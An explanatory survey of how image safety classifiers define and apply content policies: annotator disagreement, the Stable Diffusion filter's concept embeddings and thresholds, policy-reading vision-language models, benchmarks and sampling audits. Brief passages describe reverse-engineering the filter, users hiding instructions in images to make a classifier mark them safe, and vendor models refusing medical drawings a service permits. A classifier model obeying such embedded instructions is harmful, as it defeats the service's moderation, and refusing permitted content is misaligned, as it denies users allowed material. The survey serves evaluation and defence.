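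Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) published an earlier analysis of the DIVE study, then called DICES-T2I, in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They found that 25% of the images were safe according to most of the trained policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse group of untrained raters. The two groups again differed most on bias, though the policy raters were stricter on some violent images. In an older study of chatbot text, the trained raters were stricter overall.

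The researchers think these results may reflect gaps in the policy. That is plausible, but the two groups also answered different questions. Policy raters applied written rules, while the others reported how harmful they found an image. The researchers also did not record the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they cannot separate the effect of training from that of background. A clearer test would be to ask the same people first for their own opinion and then for a label under the policy.

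### Reasons that a rating scale misses

DIVE's raters could explain their scores in a comment, and *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 5,372 comments they left. Raters commented on only about one rating in six, and a third of them never commented, so the comments overrepresent talkative raters. The comments still show that raters can give the same score for quite different reasons.

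Some raters judged the prompt as well as the picture, although their instructions gave priority to the picture. One wrote that "even though the prompt is bad the photo generated is fine". Another rater might give the same pair a high harm score because of the prompt's wording. Training an image-only classifier on that score would teach it to flag a harmless picture.

Other comments concerned ambiguity and image quality. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", raters selected violence 28 times, and several remarked that viewers would take the paint for blood without the explanation. An annotator applying a rule against blood would need to know whether to judge what the liquid is or what it looks like. Raters also disagreed about badly drawn faces. One dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another took the distortion in a different image as a sign of pain. Better generators will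 reduce the number of distorted faces but not the ambiguity between paint and blood.

A picture of a secretary sitting on a table received 19 labels for sexual content and 18 for stereotyping. UnsafeBench allows only one predominant category per image, so its data would record only one of these concerns. Wang and colleagues noticed that comments often seemed to focus on nudity over other concerns, perhaps because it is easier to identify than a stereotype. They suggest asking for a primary and a secondary label, and asking about image quality separately from harm.

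Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, in 233 comments. Nearly half of these comments were about violent content, but the next largest share were about images that raters had labelled not harmful. A developer who asks annotators only whether an image is "unsafe" cannot tell whether they mean it scared them or it could hurt someone.

Group identity did not explain people's reasons in any simple way either. The difference between women's and men's harm scores hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, so the many sexual images of women explain little of it. For one pair whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater called the image safe and every other rater called it unsafe. With about 32 ratings per pair, only around six of those raters would have been Black, so the case is weak evidence about Black people's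 views in general. But a majority vote would have labelled the image unsafe and hidden the split.

### Choosing a label when people disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide annotator disagreement into three kinds, each with its own remedy. They studied text, but the division also works for images. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

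| Source of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | An annotator labels the prompt instead of the picture | Better training and quality checks |
| An unclear rule | The policy does not mention swastikas on teaching materials | A clearer rule |
| Different values | Annotators disagree about whether a school poster should ever show a swastika | A decision about whose view the rule should follow |

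The last two can be hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Asking annotators for their reasons helps, but it takes time, and people cannot always explain their decisions accurately. The researchers instead trained a simple model for each annotator to predict that person's labels from the concepts in a text, such as weapons or drugs. Comparing these models can show that one annotator treats any mention of a weapon as unsafe while another does not. In tests on labels produced by AI models, the predictions were more than 80% accurate.

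Majority voting treats all three kinds of disagreement alike. It is easy to apply and corrects isolated slips, which may be enough when the rule is clear. It cannot fix an unclear rule, and where annotators' values differ, the label reflects the view of whichever group has more annotators.

Keeping the individual votes avoids some of the damage with almost no extra work. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), three AI models label each image. If they disagree, they see one another's reasons and vote again, and if they still disagree, three stronger models decide by majority. The researchers keep the vote counts, so they can identify the split decisions later. A tester with such counts could report a classifier's errors on unanimous images separately from its errors on divided ones. However, unanimous AI raters may still all make the same mistake. In the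 DIVE study, scores from a small Google model barely correlated with human ratings (0.02). The correlation rose only to about 0.23 when the prompt told the model to take the perspective of a particular demographic group, though larger models may do better.

A dataset builder could instead publish a separate score for each group, which would have kept the disagreement over the slur visible. But this method needs a great many raters. DIVE collected 32 ratings per pair across 30 groups, which is about one per group and too few to make a group's score reliable for any single picture. Even that cost more than $14,000 for 1,000 pairs, at $22.50 per rater. A service with separate scores would also still have to decide whether to show or block each picture. If it blocked everything that any group disliked, it would refuse far too much, and if it averaged the scores, the smaller groups would be outvoted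 again.

A single binding policy is the best of the three options for the labels that train and test a service's classifier. Testers can call a decision an error only if a rule defines the right decision, and Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that detailed guidelines can make people apply such a rule consistently. But annotators can apply a bad policy just as consistently. If a policy omits stereotypes, trained raters will reliably pass images that contain them, and the labels will look excellent because kappa is high.

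Group scores are more useful before the policy is final. If South Asian raters repeatedly flag pictures that everyone else passes, the policy writers should look at those pictures and decide whether the rule has missed something. For the swastika, they could ask a varied group of people whether a school history poster may show one, then write the decision into the guidelines with example images. Annotators would then apply that decision even if they disagreed with it.

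## How classifiers apply a definition

A service that has a policy and some images labelled under it still needs software to apply the policy to unlabelled images. Many classifiers have a definition built in, so a developer who wants a different one has to alter the classifier. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the policy's text with each image and judges the image by that text.

### Comparing a picture with fixed concepts

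Stable Diffusion's filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. CLIP gives a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. The filter came without documentation, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out its design from the code. The filter compares the embedding of each generated image with 17 fixed embeddings, each representing a sensitive concept. It measures how closely two embeddings match by their cosine similarity:

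similarity(v, c) = (v · c) ÷ (|v| × |c|)

Here v is the image's embedding and c is the concept's. To get v · c, the filter multiplies the numbers in the same position in each embedding and adds up the results. |v| and |c| are the lengths of the two embeddings. If embeddings had only two numbers, an image at (3, 4) and a concept at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The maximum is 1, for embeddings that point in the same direction.

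Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter blacks out an image if its similarity to any of the 17 concepts exceeds that concept's threshold. Three more "special care" concepts do not block an image by themselves, but if an image matches one of them, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17. The table shows invented values for the nursing student's anatomical drawing, assuming a match with a special care concept lowers the thresholds by 0.01.

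| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Similarity minus threshold | After the thresholds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special care concept | 0.212 | 0.210 | +0.002 | Unchanged |
| Concept A | 0.195 | 0.200 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Concept B | 0.150 | 0.190 | −0.040 | −0.030 |

The drawing would have passed on concepts A and B alone. Because it also slightly resembles the special care concept, it exceeds the threshold for concept A, and the filter blocks it.

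The concept list and the thresholds together define "unsafe" for the filter. If nothing on the list resembles a swastika, no reasonable threshold will make the filter catch one. The filter can measure how much a drawing resembles "nude", but it cannot apply a rule with an exception, such as "nudity, except in medical drawings". A developer could add a medical concept that raises the other thresholds, but pornography with a clinical look would then pass more easily too.

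Users of the filter cannot read this definition because the developers released only the 17 embeddings and did not identify the concepts (*DiffGuard*, 2024). Outsiders can embed candidate words and look for close matches, but they may not find the exact wording. Boykis (2022) points to an adjustable number in the code. According to the programmers' comment, raising it strengthens the filter but blocks more benign images. Changing this number broadens or narrows all 17 concepts at once, even if the written policy stays the same.

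Q16 uses a similar comparison. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the classifier as matching an image's CLIP embedding against a fixed set of embeddings and converting the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The result therefore depends partly on which embeddings are in the set, and the probabilities add up to 1 even when the image closely resembles none of them.

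### Learning a definition from labelled images

LAION's NSFW Detector also starts from a CLIP embedding but has no list of concepts. A small three-layer network turns the embedding into one score between 0 and 1, according to *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024). The developers trained only this network, not CLIP, on about 242,000 images from the LAION-5B dataset. In their audit, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia counted any image with a score above 0.7 as NSFW.

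The training images and their labels determine what this classifier treats as NSFW. If they include many nude paintings labelled safe, the network may learn an unwritten exception for art. If they include no anatomical drawings, the nursing student's score depends on which other images the drawing resembles. LAION's developers do not specify how they chose the images, so a service that adopts the detector cannot know which exceptions the detector has learned.

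A service that moves the threshold changes only how strict the classifier is. Suppose the anatomical drawing scores 0.80 and a pornographic photograph scores 0.72. A threshold of 0.70 blocks both, 0.75 blocks only the drawing, and 0.85 passes both. No threshold passes the drawing and blocks the photograph. To get that result, the developer would have to retrain the network on images labelled by a rule that distinguishes the two.

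How a service uses a classifier's scores can also narrow the definition. Another classifier in the audit, NSFW-CNN, gives each image five scores, for "porn", "hentai" (explicit drawings in the style of Japanese comics), "sexy", "neutral" and "drawings". Leu and colleagues classified an image as NSFW only if its "porn" score was above 0.7. An explicit cartoon with a high "hentai" score and a low "porn" score would not be classified as NSFW. A developer could correct this by changing one line of code, without retraining the network.

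A classifier can also have a separate learned layer for each category. The multi-headed classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* uses CLIP with five small networks, one for each of that paper's themes. A service could ignore the political network and keep the rest, or train another network for self-harm. It would still need new labels to change the definition of "violent".

Outsiders rarely learn much about the training data. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse material, with sections on definitions, dataset composition and evaluation. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome it as a rare exception. Outsiders generally cannot lawfully inspect such images, so a careful description of the data is the closest they can get to reading this classifier's definition.

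### Detecting body parts

NudeNet detects particular body parts, draws a box around each one, and gives it a label and a confidence score. The user decides which labels count as nudity and how high the score must be.

Of these designs, NudeNet is the closest to a written rule based on anatomy. Without retraining the detector, a service can count bare buttocks to follow the EU's list of intimate parts, or ignore them to follow the Take It Down Act's list. But a list of body parts cannot represent the rest of a nudity policy. A picture of a sexual act under a blanket may contain none of the listed parts. The anatomical drawing does contain them, so a service that wanted a medical exception would have to combine NudeNet with something that recognises medical drawings.

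Researchers often use such detectors to measure whether a generator still produces nudity, but their thresholds differ. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* keeps NudeNet detections with a confidence of at least 0.6. *Concept Corrector* (2025), which also counts exposed body parts, uses 0.5. With the same detector, a breast detected with 0.55 confidence would count as nudity at 0.5 but not at 0.6.

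The confidence score reflects how clearly the detector recognises a body part, not how explicit the picture is. A small nude in the background of a painting may score 0.95, while a pornographic photograph taken in poor light may score 0.55. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would remove the photograph from the count but keep the painting. A generator that made bodies blurrier could appear safer by this measure, even if viewers could still easily see what the pictures showed.

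### Classifiers that read the policy

Image classifiers that read a written policy are usually vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In principle, a service could give such a model the rule "block visible genitals, except in medical drawings" and add an exception for sculpture the next day. But developers have often trained these models on one fixed list of categories, and the models may have learned that list better than they learned to follow instructions.

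LlavaGuard takes an image and a policy and returns a safety rating with reasons. Its developers trained it on several versions of the policy, all with the same nine categories. Piao and colleagues object that it cannot recognise kinds of harm outside those categories. Users of ShieldGemma 2, the image version of Google's ShieldGemma, can adjust both the prompt and the threshold, so its definition of unsafe content is partly in words and partly in a number.

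OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy a developer supplies, but the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a text classifier, so an image service could use it to check prompts but not pictures. OpenAI's own image service checks pictures with a monitor that the company also trained to reason about content policies, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card.

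gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company trained that tool by rewarding it for reaching the same decisions as human experts when it applied a policy. OpenAI can now update a policy in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier, and it often begins with stricter policies when it releases a new model. Reasoning takes more computing power and time, which matters for a check that runs on every picture.

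Even a model trained for this purpose often makes a mistake when it has several policies to apply. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger of two versions classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy supplied, and the smaller one 43.6%. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so accuracy on a single policy can be much higher. For example, a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time, assuming independent mistakes.

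Developers do not always have to write these policies themselves. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced a set of policies for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts. A small service can adopt such a policy in minutes, and it then also adopts OpenAI's view of what teenagers should see.

### Writing a policy for a machine

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) gives this approach its name and compares it with the older way of building a classifier. In the older process, policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of items, and a model learns from the labels. Annotators make mistakes, but these can average out over many labels. With a policy-as-prompt, the model has only the policy text, so the text has to convey everything the writers meant.

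Researchers at Spotify tested how much a policy's wording affects a classifier's accuracy. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same policies in different styles and had it classify 2,115 written playlist requests that a music platform's moderators had labelled. It was most accurate with policies that used headings and bullet points, and least accurate with wordy ones. Adding new facts and examples, however, raised average accuracy. Policy writers should presumably add missing information, but not use more words to say the same thing.

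Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one more concise, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some requests. The experiment used only text and one small, older model, but the problem would be serious for an image service. Someone could tidy the punctuation of a nudity policy, see no change in overall accuracy, and not notice that the classifier now blocked different medical drawings. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several formats and recording every change to the prompt, with the reason for it.

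They also warn that companies may start to choose policies that models can process easily over policies that serve their users well. Facebook made a similar compromise for human reviewers when it favoured criteria that anyone could observe. The temptation may be greater with a model, because a policy writer can try ten wordings in an afternoon and keep the one that scores best on the test set.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt alone cannot reliably govern a model's behaviour. One reason is that the company that built the model usually has its own instructions, which take priority over those of the service using it. A medical publisher could allow nudity in anatomical drawings, for example, but the model might still refuse to process them. People can also try to override the moderation policy with instructions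 hidden in the content. A user could request an image containing text that tells the classifier to mark it safe.

Neumann and colleagues also object to reducing people's role in moderation. Moderators who discuss a hard case may discover that the rule is wrong, and users who appeal may persuade them to change it. A community that gives its rules to a model may lose these discussions and eventually rewrite the rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for a mistake.

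The technical part of this critique draws on earlier research, and the paper adds no experiments. The argument about responsibility applies equally to Stable Diffusion's filter, which cannot answer an appeal either. People cannot review every picture on a service that generates billions of them, but they can decide what the policy says, examine a sample of decisions and hear complaints. A service that saves money by using a policy-reading classifier could spend some of the savings on this work.

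### Edited pictures under five policies

If a model follows the policy, its decision on an image should change when the policy changes. SafeEditBench tests this with 62 image pairs that Piao and colleagues had people label under five policies. The unsafe images come from LlavaGuard's test set, and the researchers made the safe versions with Google's image editor, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The two versions should be hard to tell apart for a classifier that relies on the general look of a scene.

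The table shows accuracy for the most permissive policy, under which every image is safe, and F1 in percent for the other policies. The researchers built their classifier, SafeGuard-VL, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model.

| Model | 1 (most permissive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
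| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on LlavaGuard's images | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained with edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

Llama Guard's perfect score under the first policy doesn't show that it can apply the policy, since a classifier that passed every image would get the same score. The high scores under the strictest policy are also less impressive than they look. Under that policy, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a classifier that blocked every image would have an F1 of about 74%, higher than any model in the table.

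The specialised classifiers did no better than the general model they were meant to improve on, except for a small gain from training on the edited pairs. Averaged across the five columns, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 49.3 and the best version of SafeGuard-VL scores 50.4. (Piao and colleagues' published overall scores differ slightly but put the models in the same order.) With only 62 pairs, a difference of about one point could easily be chance. The gain may also come from the model learning to recognise traces of editing as a sign that an image is safe, since the researchers used the same editing process for the training and test pairs.

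SafeGuard-VL's full training has two stages. In the first, Piao and colleagues collected about 100,000 web images, many of them unsafe, and had Qwen2.5-VL caption them. The captions tended to leave out explicit details, so a more permissive model put these back, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on the corrected captions. In the second, the model received an image with a policy and earned a reward for labelling the image correctly under that policy. The versions in the table went through only the second stage.

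The first stage is meant to teach the model what an image shows, and the second what a policy forbids. The full method considerably improved results on UnsafeBench, where the policy is fixed. This suggests that the captions helped the model recognise unsafe content, but does not show that the model became better at following a new policy.

Training a classifier on one policy can damage its ability to apply others. After ordinary supervised training on the most permissive policy, Qwen2.5-VL scored 100 under that policy and 0 under the other four, because it had learned to answer "safe" every time. QwenGuard, a model related to LlavaGuard, also lost much of its ability to follow other instructions. It scored 12.1 on a general test of visual questions, compared with 54.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene, it responded with a safety assessment.

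### Computing labels from rules

Piao and colleagues needed people to relabel each image for every policy. Song and colleagues avoided this in PolicyShiftBench, which tests 265 images under 28 policies. They recorded the facts about each image once, then used a program to work out its label under each policy.

They call these facts attributes. For nudity, the attributes include exposed genitals or female nipples, swimwear, sexually suggestive acts, and a medical or educational context. Each policy has a written description and a rule that a computer can apply:

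z(x) = f(A(x))

Here x is the image, A(x) is its list of attributes for one category, and f is the rule of the policy in force. The result z is 1 if the policy blocks the image and 0 if it passes. Every test question combines seven policies, each covering a different category, such as nudity, violence or privacy. The final label is "block" if at least one policy blocks the image.

The nursing student's drawing shows exposed genitals or nipples (E = 1) in a medical or educational context (M = 1). We assume that all the other nudity attributes are 0.

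| Policy | Relevant part of the rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict family | Block if E | 1 | Block |
| Medical | Block if E and not M | 1 and not 1 = 0 | Pass |

The full rules also block images for other reasons, such as sex toys or suggestive acts, but none of these applies to the drawing. The picture and its attributes are the same in both rows, so the different labels must come from the policy. An auditor who disagrees with a label can find out whether an attribute is wrong or a rule is bad, which is much harder with an annotator's single vote.

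However, any error in the rules carries over to the labels, and the researchers' general policy for social media contradicts itself. Its description allows medical and educational content, but its rule makes exceptions only for art and for cultural or sporting nudity. The program would therefore label the anatomical drawing "block", and a model that followed the description and allowed the drawing would lose a point.

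Some of the policies would also be unsuitable for a real service. The medical policy allows images that sexualise minors if the context is medical. The researchers presumably wanted to allow paediatric diagrams, since the attribute also covers child nudity, but a real policy would need separate rules for nudity and sexualisation. The school policy blocks hate symbols even in historical material, so it would block the teacher's swastika poster. A benchmark can use strange policies to test whether models follow instructions, but a high score doesn't mean the policies are suitable for use.

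Three AI models recorded whether each image had each of 53 attributes, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 decisions about 8,973 images, but most of those decisions were easy because the attribute was plainly absent, such as beef in an anatomical drawing. The remaining 2.5% amounts to about 1.3 disputed attributes per image, and a single wrong attribute can reverse a label.

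Some attributes also require judgment. One covers visuals "promoting" terrorism or hate ideologies, with swastikas as an example. A model has to decide whether the history poster promotes Nazism or merely shows its symbol before it can record this attribute. Another depends on whether a product imitates a brand to deceive or to satirise. In these cases, the model makes the difficult judgment when it records the attribute rather than when it assigns the label, and the researchers' rules cannot make that judgment more consistent.

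The researchers had people check the benchmark. Reviewers who saw the official answers accepted 95% of them as reasonable. Reviewers who saw only the image and the policies reached the official answer in 88% to 90% of cases. Seeing an answer probably makes people more willing to accept it, so somewhat more than 5% of the official answers may be doubtful.

### Scoring a change of policy

A model can get a respectable-looking F1 score without using the image or the policy. In PolicyShiftBench, half of the correct answers are "block". A model that always blocks catches every violation, so its recall is 100%, and half of its flags are right, so its precision is 50%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

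Song and colleagues therefore designed the Policy Shift Score. They group the test questions by image and category, and within each group they pair every question whose answer is "pass" with every question whose answer is "block". A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Its score for a group is the share of pairs it gets right, and the Policy Shift Score is the average of the group scores.

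Suppose an image is judged under two policies that allow it and two that block it. Matching each policy that allows it with each that blocks it makes four pairs. A model that wrongly blocks the image under one permissive policy but answers the other three questions correctly has an accuracy of 75%. It gets only two of the four pairs right, so the group's score is 50%. A model that always blocks gets one side of every pair wrong and scores 0.

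Answering by coin toss would get both sides of a pair right a quarter of the time, for a score of about 25. A model that scores well below 25 tends to give the same answer for an image whatever the policy, rather than answering at random.

The table gives average results over two halves of the benchmark, with the two imaginary classifiers for comparison.

| Model | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score | Time per image (seconds) |
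|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 66.7 | 0 | – |
| Coin toss | 50 | 25 | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.08 |
| SafeGuard-VL (reward stage only) | 51.0 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 |

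All four specialised classifiers from other developers scored far lower than random coin-toss decisions would. GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its Policy Shift Score shows its decisions almost never changed correctly with the policy. Llama Guard 4 passed most images under every policy. A service that used one of these classifiers with its own rules might believe the rules were being enforced when they had hardly any effect.

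The general commercial models did better, and their makers have since released newer ones. Scores also rose with model size. Qwen2.5-VL had a Policy Shift Score of 4.8 with 7 billion parameters and 27.4 with 72 billion. Letting a larger Qwen model reason before answering raised its score from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds.

### Training a model to notice the policy

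PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was both the most accurate model and one of the fastest. They first trained it on images with a full set of policies, changing the order and labels of the policies so that the model could not rely on their position. They then added 1,908 pairs of questions about the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. For each pair, the training applies this penalty:

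penalty = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, s₂ is its score under the permissive policy, and m is the gap the researchers want between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. If the permissive score falls to 0.5, the penalty disappears. A model that gives an image the same score under every policy always receives the full penalty. When the researchers trained on the same pairs without this penalty, average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement.

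The comparison with other models still gives PolicyShiftGuard an advantage, because the same researchers wrote the policies for training and testing, and 16 of the 28 test policies also appear in the training data. The other 12 are new to the model but use the same attributes and writing style. On the half of the benchmark with familiar policies, the 7B model was right 86.3% of the time, close to the human reviewers' 88%. On the half with new policies, its accuracy fell to 69.9%, while the reviewers reached 90%.

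Much of this drop came from one unusual rule, from an identity-checking service, that blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. The 7B model, which had learned privacy rules that do roughly the opposite, answered only 15.3% of these questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.0% correctly and was more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard on the new policies overall.

The Policy Shift Score probably misses this failure. The half with new policies contains only one privacy policy, so no image there can be allowed by one privacy policy and blocked by another. Without such pairs, the model can get nearly all the privacy questions wrong and still score high. Services should therefore also check accuracy for each policy, especially if one of their rules reverses the usual idea of what is unsafe.

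SafeEditBench is a fairer test because Gemini wrote its policies and people outside Song's team labelled its images. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 on it, compared with 48.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This suggests the model learned something general about following policies, though the gain is much smaller than on its makers' own benchmark.

Neither benchmark uses policies like those of a large platform. Song and colleagues' policies are in English and mostly consist of a few lines listing blocked and allowed content, while Meta's published policy is more than 26,000 words long. A model that can follow "nudity is allowed in medical contexts" may still fail to find the one relevant exception in a document of that length.

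## Measuring errors against the stated categories

A benchmark score measures how well a classifier did on images that other people chose and labeled under their own rules. A service that wants to know how often its classifier blocks anatomical drawings or passes pornography has to audit the classifier against the service's own policy.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first records the exact policy text, the enforcement guideline, the classifier's version and its threshold. If the policy changes during the audit, some labels will follow the old rule and some the new one, and the difference will look like classifier error. The technical setup can also mislead an auditor. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, reports that the published settings for a classifier called ImageGuard omitted a switch for part of the trained model. The paper describes restoring that part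 without confirmation from ImageGuard's developers.

Next, the auditor draws a sample, choosing its size and selection method before seeing any results. The sample must include images that the classifier passed, because reviewing only flagged images can reveal wrongful blocks but not missed violations.

Annotators then label the sample under the policy without seeing the classifier's decisions, which could sway them. The reviewers of Song and colleagues' benchmark, for example, agreed with the official answers more often when they could see those answers. Mixing flagged and passed images in one queue also keeps annotators from guessing what the classifier decided.

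The auditor calculates error rates for each category, because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a classifier catches 855 of 900 sexual images and 45 of 100 hateful ones. Its overall recall is 90%, but it misses more than half of the hateful images. Each rate also needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates consistent with the result. If a sample contains only 20 hateful images and the classifier catches 18, the measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

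Finally, the auditor reviews the errors one by one. The classifier may have misjudged the image, the annotators may have mislabelled it, or the rule may not settle the case. Retraining the classifier fixes only its own misjudgments. If the policy doesn't say whether a history poster may show a swastika, someone has to clarify the rule.

### Why random samples miss rare violations

Suppose a service generates 1,000,000 images, of which 0.5% violate its policy. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

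| | Classifier flags the image | Classifier passes the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image violates the policy | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Image is acceptable | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flags are correct, a precision of 18%. An auditor can estimate precision to within about 4 percentage points by reviewing a random sample of just 400 flagged images, about 74 of which will be violations.

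Missed violations are much harder to measure, because only about one in 1,950 passed images is a miss. A random sample of 2,000 passed images contains about one miss on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. If the auditor finds exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for total misses runs from about 12 to about 2,700, so recall could be anywhere from 62% to almost 100%. Annotators would have to label roughly 195,000 passed images to find about 100 misses.

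A low rate of labelling mistakes can also greatly distort the recall estimate. If annotators wrongly call one acceptable image in 200 a violation, they will report about ten false misses in the sample alongside the real one. The auditor would then estimate recall at about 46% instead of 90%. A second person should therefore recheck every apparent miss, along with some of the images labelled acceptable, so that corrections can add misses as well as remove them.

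### Sampling by score

If the classifier works reasonably well, many of its misses will have scores just below the threshold, so an auditor can find more of them with the same amount of labelling by sampling more heavily there. In this invented example, the auditor divides the 975,600 passed images into three bands by score and takes most of the sample from the top band.

| Score | Passed images | Actual misses | Images sampled | Misses expected in the sample | Images that each sampled image represents |
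|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 15,600 | 390 | 1,200 | 30 | 13 |
| Middle | 160,000 | 80 | 400 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Low | 800,000 | 30 | 400 | 0.015 | 2,000 |

The sample of 2,000 now contains about 30 misses instead of one. But the auditor can't divide 30 by 2,000 to get the miss rate, because the sample overrepresents high scores. Each miss has to count for all the images that it represents:

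estimated misses = the sum, over all bands, of (images in the band ÷ images sampled from it) × misses found in it

If the auditor finds 30 misses in the top band and none elsewhere, the estimate is 13 × 30 = 390 misses. The 95% confidence interval for the top band is roughly 260 to 560, which is far more useful than a range of 12 to 2,700.

This precision applies only to the top band. The example has another 110 misses in the lower bands, and the sample will usually contain none of them. If it included one from the lowest band, that image would add 2,000 to the estimate. Finding no misses among 400 low-scoring images would not rule out several thousand misses in that band.

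Sampling by score therefore works worst when a classifier fails to recognise a whole type of content. A filter with no concept resembling a swastika may give every swastika a low score, so an auditor sampling by score would rarely see one. To find such failures, the auditor can draw part of the sample from images that users reported, that a differently built classifier flagged, or whose prompts contain certain words. The same weighting works as long as every image has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

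### How platforms estimate prevalence

Social media companies face the same sampling problem when they estimate how much prohibited material people see. Meta and YouTube sample views rather than posts, have reviewers label the content, and report the share of views that were of violating material. Widely viewed posts therefore affect the estimate more than rarely viewed ones. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, then adjusts the estimate to compensate.

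In its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2020, Meta estimated that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views on Facebook. YouTube estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of that year were of videos that broke any of its rules. Each company measures against its own policy, so it can lower its figure by permitting more content.

An image service should report prevalence both for the images it generates and for those it shows. In the example with a million images, 0.5% of the generated images violate the policy, but only 500 of the 975,600 images shown do, or about 0.05%. The first figure depends mainly on the generator and the requests it receives, while the second also depends on the classifier. Neither figure accounts for how many people see an image after a user shares it.

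It may be tempting to skip the labelling and use the share of images that the classifier flags. In the example, that share is 2.44%, nearly five times the true prevalence. If the service knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate) = (0.0244 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005

This gives the right answer of 0.5%, but it is extremely sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate rose to 2.2% and the service still used 2%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.73%. The service might then report a 45% rise in violations when only the false positive rate had risen slightly.

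### UnsafeBench's results

UnsafeBench is the best-known comparison of image safety classifiers, although its results now mainly document the field in 2024. Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, each on the categories they considered it to cover. They gave the vision-language models three differently worded prompts for every image and took the majority answer. They counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", because the image had apparently triggered the model's own safeguards.

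The table lists the best F1 in each category and the scores Piao and colleagues later reported for the fully trained version of SafeGuard-VL.

| Category | Best of the eight classifiers | SafeGuard-VL (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.847 (GPT-4V) | 0.890 |
| Shocking | 0.839 (GPT-4V) | 0.790 |
| Illegal activity | 0.780 (GPT-4V) | 0.620 |
| Political | 0.780 (GPT-4V) | 0.749 |
| Violence | 0.738 (GPT-4V) | 0.705 |
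| Harassment | 0.681 (GPT-4V) | Not tested |
| Deception | 0.673 (GPT-4V) | 0.667 |
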